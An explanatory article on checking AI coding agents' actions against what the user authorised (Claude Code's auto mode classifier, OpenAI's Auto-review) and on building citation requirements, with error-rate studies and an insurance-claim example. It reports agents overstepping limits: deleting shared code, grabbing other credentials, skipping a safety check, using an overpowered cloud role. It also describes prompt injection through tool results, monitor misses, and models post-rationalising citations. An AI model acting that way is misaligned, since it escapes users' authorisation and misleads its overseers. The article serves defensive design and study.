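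These individual complaints don't show how often such problems occur, but OpenAI confirms much of the background. It apologized for the disruption and says it fixed a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. Those users could apply again, but approval wasn't guaranteed. More generally, OpenAI says that verification doesn't support retries or appeals, and that support staff can't override or explain a result.

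Some of this secrecy has a reason, since detailed explanations could help impostors pass. But a programme meant to correct a filter's mistakes also needs a way to correct its own. The insurer can do this more easily because it already knows its staff. If the database wrongly keeps Osei out of a file, a supervisor can check and correct the assignment so that Osei can work on the claim.

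## Checking an agent's actions against what the user authorised

Even when Osei is entitled to make a request, the agent can do something Osei never approved. Suppose Osei asks it to "clean up the duplicates in the Alvarez claim". The agent finds two physiotherapy entries a week apart, both reading "weekly session attended", mistakes one for a copy and deletes it. Osei is allowed to work on this claim and delete entries from it, so neither the request filter nor the database stops the deletion. Alvarez now has five weeks of physiotherapy on record instead of six, so the policy no longer seems to cover the scan.

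An action check is meant to catch actions the user didn't authorise. It could have stopped the agent that deleted shared code after a request to "clean up old branches". Anthropic describes similar cases. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, although it might have been someone else's. Another agent hit a login error and searched the machine for other credentials. When a software release failed a safety check, a third agent retried it with an option that skips the check. These users had asked for a result but hadn't agreed to the agent's target or method.

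### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code's action check, a second model called the classifier decides on risky actions in place of the user. Each action goes through up to five steps:

1. Fixed rules settle the easy cases. Tools that only read files can run at once, as can commands that the user has allowed by a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
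2. Most edits to files inside the project run without a check, because the user can review and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the code.
3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the fast filter blocks an action, a slower stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding.
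5. If the reasoning stage also blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal with a reason. It may look for a safer way to do the task but must not try to get around the block.

After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets ordinary permission prompts again. A wrong refusal therefore usually requires one retry. When Claude Code runs unattended, there may be nobody to prompt. Anthropic originally ended such runs when they reached either limit, but according to its current documentation, the agent keeps working and the action stays blocked.

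Because edits skip review, an agent could write a harmful program into a project file and then run it with a harmless-looking command. Anthropic therefore instructs the classifier to judge what the program would do, not just the command that starts it.

The classifier's rules have four levels, which Anthropic describes in its configuration guide:

| Level | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard denial | Blocks the action whatever the user says | Sending secrets to an outside address |
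| Soft denial | Blocks the action unless an exception or the user's instruction permits it | A force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history |
| Exception | Lifts a soft denial | Installing software the project already lists |
| Explicit instruction | Lifts any remaining soft denial | "Force-push this branch" |

"Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push. Neither does "you can force-push", because it doesn't name the branch. Similarly, Osei's request to clean up duplicates wouldn't authorise deleting the 17 September physiotherapy entry, but "delete the 17 September entry" would. An approval normally covers one action, so a second force-push needs new permission.

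### Why the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary because it could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example if the agent wrote that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier.

It also removes tool results, which is where prompt injections enter. If the agent follows an instruction on a web page to send a password file to an outside address, the classifier sees only the attempt to send the file, which the user didn't request, and not the page. A separate scanner checks tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

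However, the classifier has little information about what an action will affect. In the "cancel my job" case, its input would include the job number in the delete command but not where the agent had found the number. At the insurer, its input would include Osei's request and a command to delete an entry, but not the two entries, so it couldn't determine whether they were duplicates.

Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's commentary and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

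Anthropic has since given the classifier a few more facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination for a project's code is public or private. These checks are less risky than showing the classifier every tool result, because each one supplies a specific fact rather than whatever text the agent has found.

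When an agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, the second treats the instructions as if they came from the user, so everything in them looks authorised. Auto mode therefore compares the instructions with the user's actual request before the second agent starts, and reviews its work when it finishes.

### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

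| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage receives only the actions that the fast filter has blocked. It can release them but can't block any others, so adding it can only lower the false-positive rate and raise the false-negative rate.

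Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The fast filter alone would stop about nine of them, along with 849 harmless actions. With the reasoning stage added, auto mode would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. This would spare users about 800 wrong refusals and raise the share of correct refusals from 1% to 17%, but one more dangerous action would get through. That trade-off looks worthwhile for ordinary coding, where users who face hundreds of wrong refusals may turn the check off. It looks worse if one missed action could erase a company's customer records.

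The 17% is also uncertain. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic found the cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Overeager actions that nobody noticed aren't in the sample, and those might be harder or easier for the classifier to catch.

### When consent is vague

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

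A better-worded instruction may not be enough, because the user's request often lacks the information the classifier needs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the action checks in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents carried out 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, each with an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key listed only the user's own files, but the agent tried to delete someone else's and the check approved the deletion.

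In the original runs, the checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions outside the permitted scope. Yang and colleagues then replayed the same actions with one sentence added to the request, such as an instruction to delete only development files that belonged to Alex and to the login component:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With the scope stated |
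|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The samples were small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code. In three runs with the original requests, its check missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24. The table also can't be used to rank the products, because each one judged its own agent's actions.

Calling all these approvals errors is somewhat harsh. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made them out of scope appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so no check could have applied it. But Anthropic designed its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, and a check that consistently did so would have blocked more of these actions.

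Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem. The Codex check missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. For the same reason, it blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

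More information about the files and jobs didn't help by itself either. In a version of the check that Yang and colleagues ran with several models, adding tool results left the miss rate at about 60%. Stating the scope in the request brought the miss rate to 9%, and adding tool results then cut it to 2%. Information about who owns a file is useful only if the check's input also shows that ownership matters. This weakens the case for hiding tool results from the classifier, although showing them would also expose it to prompt injection.

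The added sentence stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the checks. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks on all three products with that sentence included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that some models judge authorisation very well when given the evidence. They tested the same operation with and without valid permission, such as a refund made before or after a manager withdrew a clerk's authority. Two of the eight set-ups, including one that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, judged all 160 cases correctly. A filter built to detect harmful content approved 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, because a refund looks equally harmless whether or not it is permitted.

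They also found that a second check can do more harm than good. Of 1,215 requests governed by formal access rules, the best model wrongly approved one. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard as a second reviewer removed that error but blocked 171 legitimate requests that the first model had allowed.

Osei could prevent the deletion by writing, "Delete an entry only if its date, therapist and session number all match another entry." The two physiotherapy sessions have different dates, so this instruction wouldn't allow the agent to delete either. The insurer could put the instruction in a template so that handlers don't have to remember it.

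A limit typed into the conversation can get lost in a long session, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee. A deny rule blocks matching actions before the classifier sees them, but it can't express many of the limits people write. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares Claude Code's built-in controls with the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. An automated count matched 16.6% of the rules to a control, and human checks suggested the true share was well below that. A deny rule can block a particular command or folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because that requires reading the content.

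### Attack tests and the wider release

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview for Team customers on March 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became available to all Claude Code users on July 10. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

Before that change, Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, while Apollo held others back for a second test. The classifier's miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

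The 7% comes from attacks that Apollo designed to be malicious, whereas the earlier 17% comes from agents that were trying to help, often after a request that could seem to justify the action. The 7% therefore doesn't replace the 17%, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic also added the hard denials around this time. Under these, the classifier should refuse outside transfers of code or secrets even if the user clearly agrees, so vague consent is no longer a problem for them. To make such a transfer, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Other dangerous actions still depend on how the classifier interprets the request. In one case inside Anthropic, somebody asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. Auto mode blocked it because the role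 went far beyond the request.

On October 22, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published error rates come from coding, so they may not apply to other work in those apps.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies first on a sandbox, a restricted area in which commands can change only certain folders and by default can't reach the network. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. When Codex needs to do something outside it, a separate agent called Auto-review can decide in place of the user whether to allow it.

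*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts.

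Auto-review missed 9.7% of artificial overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code or leak data. The 9.7% isn't comparable to Anthropic's 17% because Anthropic used real cases.

The companies disagree about what the reviewer should see. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that reads the user's requests, tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, such as who owns a job, although it rarely does. The extra information could help it avoid cancelling the wrong job, but also exposes it to the persuasion and planted text that Anthropic removes. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

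Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but Auto-review checks the retry too and can deny it again if the company's policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

OpenAI warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and doesn't protect against a model that is hiding its intentions. Such a model could write an innocent-looking request or do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. Auto mode similarly doesn't check edits inside the project.

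Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios 10 times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against a GPT model in Codex with Auto-review. But this is weak evidence for auto mode, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models when the check was off. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, since 19.03% succeeded against the GPT model with full access, though the sandbox may explain some of the drop to 5.83%. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

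### Can software judge what a user meant?

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people must stay involved in decisions about what an agent may do. They give five reasons:

- Users' requests are too imprecise to serve as a standard for judging actions.
- Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so even a perfect model couldn't recover it.
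- An attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the model that checks it.
- A direct rule, such as "read only files in this folder", is more reliable than a model's guess about what the user wants.
- Companies that build agents have overwhelmingly chosen human controls.

In a survey of 21 agent products as of April 2026, 15 asked users to approve actions, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write rules. None used what Wang and colleagues call intent anchoring, in which software checks the agent's actions against the user's request.

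That count was probably out of date when they made it. Auto mode had appeared in March and Auto-review in late April, and both compare actions with the user's intent. The survey includes Claude Code and Codex but lists neither feature. Anthropic later made auto mode the default, which greatly weakens one reply Wang and colleagues might make, that users still had to switch these features on, whereas intent anchoring requires no security decision from the user. Industry practice therefore no longer supports their conclusion as they claimed, but the other four reasons don't depend on the survey.

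The sources also disagree about reliability. Wang and colleagues write that human participation provides a "reliability floor" that current model-based checks can't match, but in Anthropic's trial with paid testers, auto mode stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than the testers did. Anthropic has the better evidence for routine permission prompts, even allowing for its commercial interest. Wang and colleagues also call current approval methods broken and describe users as "OK-button machines", which is consistent with the testers' performance.

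The claim that only people can supply the missing intent fits Anthropic's own results. Its classifier can compare an action with the user's words, but it does badly when those words don't make clear whether the user authorised the action. Yang and colleagues found the same problem in three products, and adding one sentence reduced it more than using a stronger model did. A person therefore has to set the limits, but needn't approve every command. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model could look for ambiguities and ask the user about them before the work starts. At the insurer, it could ask Osei what counts as a duplicate before the agent opens the claim.

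Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally is consistent with its finding that auto mode does better than users who click through approval prompts in the typical way. The company wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. Its trial didn't test such people, so nobody yet knows how much better they would do.

Some customers already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer stories, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call manually. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic also makes an exception for organisations that use its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy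 law. Their terminal sessions start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise.

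## How a citation requirement is built and enforced

An action check can establish that Osei authorised a refusal, but not that the refusal is right. That depends on what the agent concluded from the policy and the medical record. A citation requirement lets Dr Brandt check the conclusion by opening the cited clause and letter, without rereading Alvarez's whole file. It also prevents anyone from acting on a conclusion for which the agent has no source.

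### Which conclusions need a source, and which sources count

Suppose the agent drafts a refusal letter to Alvarez on 7 October that makes five claims:

1. Your policy covers a back scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy.
2. Your hospital requested the scan on 22 September, at a price of $1,150.
3. You have had only four weeks of physiotherapy.
4. Your policy was in force on 22 September.
5. You have 30 days to appeal.

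*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) argues that a search engine should cite a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because readers differ in what they find obvious. An insurer can use a narrower rule and require citations only for key conclusions, meaning statements that would change somebody's decision if they were false. Claims 1 and 3 are key conclusions because they are the grounds for the refusal, and so is claim 5, which states how long Alvarez has to challenge it. Claim 2 is not, because a wrong price would be embarrassing but wouldn't affect the refusal.

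The insurer also has to decide in advance which sources can support each kind of conclusion:

| Conclusion about | Source that counts | Source that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy covers | The policy text in force on the relevant date | A sales brochure or an older edition |
| What treatment the patient had | An entry by the person who gave it | The agent's own summary or a handler's note |
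| How to appeal | The policy and any statute in force when the letter goes out | Last year's template letter |

The newest text isn't always the right one to cite. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German police officer who ordered a blood test from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge was available to decide. That was unlawful at the time, but a change that August let the police order such tests themselves. An agent that cited today's statute would therefore reach the wrong answer, even though its citation was genuine. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) makes the same point about medical negligence, where a court may have to judge a doctor by the medical knowledge available at the time of treatment.

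### Retrieving sources and splitting the draft

The pipeline first searches for sources. Most search software for language models ranks passages by how close they are in meaning to the question. Two editions of the same policy are almost identical in meaning, so the old one can easily rank above the new one.

*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system called DeepKnown. Before ranking documents, it removes any that are out of force or apply to a different region or group of people. On 200 questions about Chinese rules, with some 73,000 documents to search, DeepKnown scored 97.7 overall, while a hosted service to which an operator uploads the documents scored 88.1. DeepKnown's makers ran the comparison, and the two systems also used different search software and language models, so the filters may explain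 only part of the gap.

Strict filters can remove the right source from a search, for example when somebody has entered the wrong date for a document. DeepKnown therefore excludes a document only when its confidence in the recorded details is high enough, and it loosens the filters one at a time if too little evidence is left.

Once the agent has written a draft, a model splits it into claims. The sentence "You have not completed the six weeks of physiotherapy that your policy requires" contains two claims, one about the policy and one about the patient, and a citation to the policy supports only the first. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft method for extracting claims. Claimify first selects the sentences that contain something checkable, then resolves ambiguous wording, and finally breaks each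 sentence into claims that make sense alone. If the context doesn't settle what a sentence means, Claimify labels the sentence as ambiguous and leaves it out.

A claim can become unclear when it is taken out of context. "You have had only four weeks of physiotherapy" needs a date and a body part, or the software might check it against sessions for a knee injury two years ago. This problem seems to be uncommon. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its researchers checked 410 claims that a model had split from longer answers. One misstated the original and 13 were unclear without it.

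Splitting helps only if each claim gets its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this on news rumours from Twitter. A model judged the rumours better when each part came with the sentences relevant to it. When the researchers repeated all the evidence after every part, the model did no better and often did worse. So the agent should support claim 3 with a particular sentence from the physiotherapist's letter, not Alvarez's entire medical record.

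### Returning the passage with its position

Some AI companies now provide software that does the attaching. A developer who uses Anthropic's *Citations* feature sends the documents along with the question, and the system divides them into sentences. The answer comes back in pieces, each with the passages that are meant to support it. For claim 3, the result might look like this, slightly simplified:

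```
Claim:             "You have had only four weeks of physiotherapy."

cited_text:        "Ms Alvarez has completed four weeks of physiotherapy. "
document_index:    1
document_title:    "Physiotherapist's letter, 3 September"
start_char_index:  212
end_char_index:    266
```

The last two numbers locate the quotation in the letter, so the approval screen can open the letter with that sentence highlighted. The document number is 1 because the count starts at zero. For a PDF, the system gives page numbers instead. Developers who want finer or coarser citations can divide a document into blocks themselves. AWS's *DocumentCharLocation* page describes a similar format with a document number and character positions.

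Anthropic says the feature won't return a citation to a document or location the developer didn't supply. This rules out invented sources, but a citation can still point to a real passage that doesn't support the claim, as in the example, where the physiotherapist never wrote "only". The system also can't detect when a supplied policy is out of date.

The feature also can't cite images, and it can cite a scanned page only if the file contains readable text, which matters to an insurer with old paper files. It doesn't guarantee a citation for every item either. An answer requested purely as structured data may have few citations or none, so Anthropic tells developers to ask for one line per item and have their own code check that each line has a value and a citation.

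### Testing each citation

A program can compare a quotation with the stored document to confirm that the passage exists. Checking that the document is current is harder, and a language model needs help with it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) took 83 medical questions that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly without any documents and added one outdated document to each. The model then got 74 of them wrong. This was a stress test, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

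In another of their tests, with older open models, dates alone made little difference. But after the researchers stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the two largest models switched to the current answer in at least 47 of 50 cases. The insurer should therefore store "valid until 31 December 2025" with an old policy as well as its publication date.

A register of replaced documents solves the problem as long as it is complete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when it isn't. They asked models to check answers that cited an outdated internet standard, and gave them the text of both the old standard and its replacement. For 24 of these answers, the researchers then added a line from a damaged register that wrongly listed the old standard as in force:

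| Model | Outdated citations caught from the two texts | Caught with the wrong register entry added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When the models were shown the register's answer, they mostly repeated it, which a simple lookup could have done. The insurer would get more from two separate checks. A program looks up the cited clause in the register, and a model that hasn't seen the result compares the clause with newer documents on the same subject. The model will raise some false alarms. In the study, models sometimes thought a newer standard had replaced an older one when it had only amended it, always when the two titles were nearly identical.

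The next test is whether the passage supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the specific facts. For claim 3, the physiotherapist's letter passes the first two tests but fails the third, because it records four weeks of treatment up to 3 September and the draft is dated 7 October.

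Claims can also lose their supporting sources when several agents share the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced faulty citations in research reports back to the agent that introduced them. Some agents made things up. Others used notes that had no source, dropped the citation, or kept only some of the sources a sentence needed. Telling the coordinating agent not to use uncited notes, and giving it source excerpts instead of other agents' summaries, raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points.

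Finally, the software has to run a second search for evidence against the claim, in this case any physiotherapy after 3 September. An agent that has searched only for proof of four weeks will find the letter and may stop there. The second search would find the two later sessions listed on Dr Brandt's approval screen.

The pipeline can then do one of four things with each claim:

| Outcome | When | Example |
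|---|---|---|
| Release | A current source fully supports the claim and nothing contradicts it | Claim 1 |
| Weaken | The source supports something narrower | "Your physiotherapist recorded four weeks up to 3 September" |
| Send to a person | Sources conflict, or the test is unsure | Claim 3, because of the two later sessions |
| Withhold | No source that counts supports the claim | Claim 5, if its only source is an old policy |

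Weakening a claim can undermine the decision that rests on it. The weakened claim "four weeks up to 3 September" is accurate, but it does not justify refusing a scan in October, so the software must stop the refusal as well as edit the sentence. The support test must also allow the result "not enough evidence". Akhter and colleagues found that when a model judged the parts of a claim, withholding judgment on doubtful parts harmed the final verdict less than judging them confidently and wrongly.

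### Citing while writing, or afterwards

An agent can cite each source as it writes, or software can find sources for the text once it is finished. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, found that 58% of the methods that use outside evidence retrieve it before writing and 18% look for it afterwards.

The evidence on whether it works better to cite while writing or add citations afterwards seems contradictory. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) found that when an early version of ChatGPT was given the passages as it wrote, its citations fully supported 73.6% of its statements. When it answered without them and software then attached the closest passage, the figure was 26.7%. But *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) recommends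 adding citations afterwards in high-stakes work. On a fact-checking test, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the sources it should have cited. Adding citations afterwards scored 75% for correctness and covered 74% of those sources.

The two studies compared different things. Gao and colleagues added late citations to answers the model had written without seeing any sources, while some of the late methods in the other study searched for evidence repeatedly and verified it. Both studies also used models far weaker than today's. Both found that good retrieval matters a great deal, whenever the citations are added.

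For a refusal letter, adding sources afterwards is riskier than having the agent cite as it writes. An agent that cites as it writes may leave a claim without a source, but a program can easily detect that. Software that adds sources later may cite a passage that merely resembles the claim, which is harder to notice because the letter looks complete. The insurer could have the agent cite as it writes and use a second pass to fill the gaps, provided the added citations go through the same tests.

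### A citation doesn't reveal the agent's reasoning

A correct citation shows that a source supports a statement, but the agent may have reached the statement without using that source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call one version of this post-rationalisation, where the model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches a document that fits.

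Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed this with a small open model. Asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about the actor. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of an unrelated Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still available. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, about one in seven citations changed in this way.

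Asking a model what influenced its answer doesn't help much. For *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B which document had mattered most to its answer, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested eleven leading models with suggestions from a user. When a suggestion had changed the answer, nine models acknowledged it only 1–31% of the time. The other two acknowledged suggestions more often, but frequently credited ones that had made no difference.

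Suppose Osei adds to the request, "Looks like another one who skipped physio." The remark might lead the agent to refuse, and the letter would still cite the policy and the physiotherapist. Dr Brandt can judge from those sources whether the refusal is correct, which matters most to Alvarez, but not whether the remark influenced it. To find out, the insurer would have to run the case several times without the remark and see whether the conclusion changes, as Zhou and colleagues did with the suggestions. This is most worthwhile for judgement calls, where the same sources could support either decision.

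### Scoring the refusal letter

Two measures summarise how well a text is cited. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. Liu and colleagues defined both in April 2023, using human judges. Later papers often credit the measures to Gao and colleagues, who automated the scoring a month later by having a model decide whether the cited passages together establish the claim.

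A citation that supports only part of a claim needs a special rule. Liu and colleagues count it if the claim's citations fully support it together and none does so alone. The letter to Alvarez has seven citations:

| Claim | Sources cited | Do they support the claim? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Six-week rule | Clause 7.2, current policy | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. Date and price | Hospital's request (date) and estimate (price) | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
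| 3. Only four weeks | Physiotherapist's letter, 3 September | No, the record ends too early | 0 of 1 |
| 4. Policy in force | Policy certificate and a sales brochure | Yes, the certificate does | 1 of 2 |
| 5. 30 days to appeal | Clause 11.3, 2025 policy | Yes, but the current policy allows 60 days | 1 of 1 |

citation recall = 4/5 = 80%

citation precision = 5/7 = 71%

Claim 5 passes because both measures depend only on whether the cited text supports the claim, and the old clause supports it. If the insurer also requires sources to be current, recall falls to 3/5 (60%) and precision to 4/7 (57%).

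Even the stricter scores make the letter look better than it is, because they give every claim the same weight. Of the three key conclusions, only the six-week rule has a sound source. The agent could raise the original recall from 80% to 90% by adding five well-cited but trivial claims, such as Alvarez's address, and the refusal would be just as wrong. An average like this is useful for comparing systems, but a letter should go out only if every key conclusion passes.

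### What the requirement costs

Computation is probably the smallest cost. For this letter, a model might run 12 times: once to draft it, once to split it into claims, and twice per claim to test the support and weigh any contrary evidence. If each run takes three seconds and the software tests all the claims at once, the letter takes 12 seconds instead of three. With Anthropic's feature, developers don't pay for quoted passages as output, though preparing the documents adds slightly to the input. Building such a system can cost more than running it. Thomson Reuters, which makes the legal assistant CoCounsel, told Anthropic that its own citation system had been "really hard to build and maintain".

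Delay becomes serious when the tests stop letters that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose the support test wrongly rejects 5% of well-supported claims and its errors are independent. A letter with five such claims then has a 23% chance of being stopped (1 − 0.95⁵). If the insurer sends 500 of these letters a day, about 113 go to a person unnecessarily, and reviewing them takes nearly four hours at two minutes each. Applying the rule only to the three key conclusions cuts this to about 71 letters and under two and a half hours.

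Some readers can't open the sources. The insurer may rely on a medical guideline that only subscribers can read, and the insurer's licence may limit how much it can quote to a patient. Onweller and colleagues' link test counts a paywalled page as a failure, which is reasonable from the reader's side because a source they can't open doesn't help them check the claim.

Private records raise a similar problem. Alvarez and Dr Brandt can see the physiotherapist's letter, but a finance clerk who processes the refusal shouldn't see the letter or even the sentence quoted from it, which would reveal part of the treatment. The software should therefore open each source with the reader's own permissions. The clerk might see only that a clinician has checked the evidence, and would have to trust that.

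The requirement can also block true conclusions. No single document in Alvarez's file states the correct total of six weeks. A test that requires a single supporting passage would reject "six weeks" and might accept "four weeks", which appears in the letter. The agent should be able to cite the letter and both later entries and show the sum, 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so that a program can check the arithmetic and Dr Brandt can check that the sessions were all for the same back problem.

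## Whether cited sources support the conclusions, and whether anyone checks

Dr Brandt can confirm the six weeks of physiotherapy only by looking at the cited records, and only if they exist and support the sum. Researchers have measured how often AI citations point to real sources that support the claims, mostly for research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations.

### Sources that don't exist

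Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that 10 models and research agents had cited. They requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They counted the address as invented if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed.

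By this measure, 3–13% of the addresses were invented, and 5–18% didn't work for one reason or another. Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented addresses lower bounds, but the estimates could also be too high, because a real page's address counts as invented if the archive never saved the page.

The two research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that ran a simpler search. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounts for the gap because it invented 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the eight models.

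In a second test, three models answered expert-written questions from 32 fields. In medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 9.4% across all fields. The difference was small for Gemini 2.5 Pro (5.3% in medicine, 4.2% overall), and GPT-5.1 did slightly better in medicine (7.1%) than overall (8.5%), although Rao and colleagues call medicine consistently problematic. The dead links include links to real pages that have since disappeared, and all three models are now old.

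Dead links are also easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave the models a short program that tests each address, and let them replace the bad ones, dead links fell below 1% for all three. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. The program also couldn't classify 10–20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. About 11% of a sample of these were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the dead-link rates.

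### Fabricated cases in court filings

Public court rulings show what happens when people rely on invented sources. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects such decisions from around the world in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

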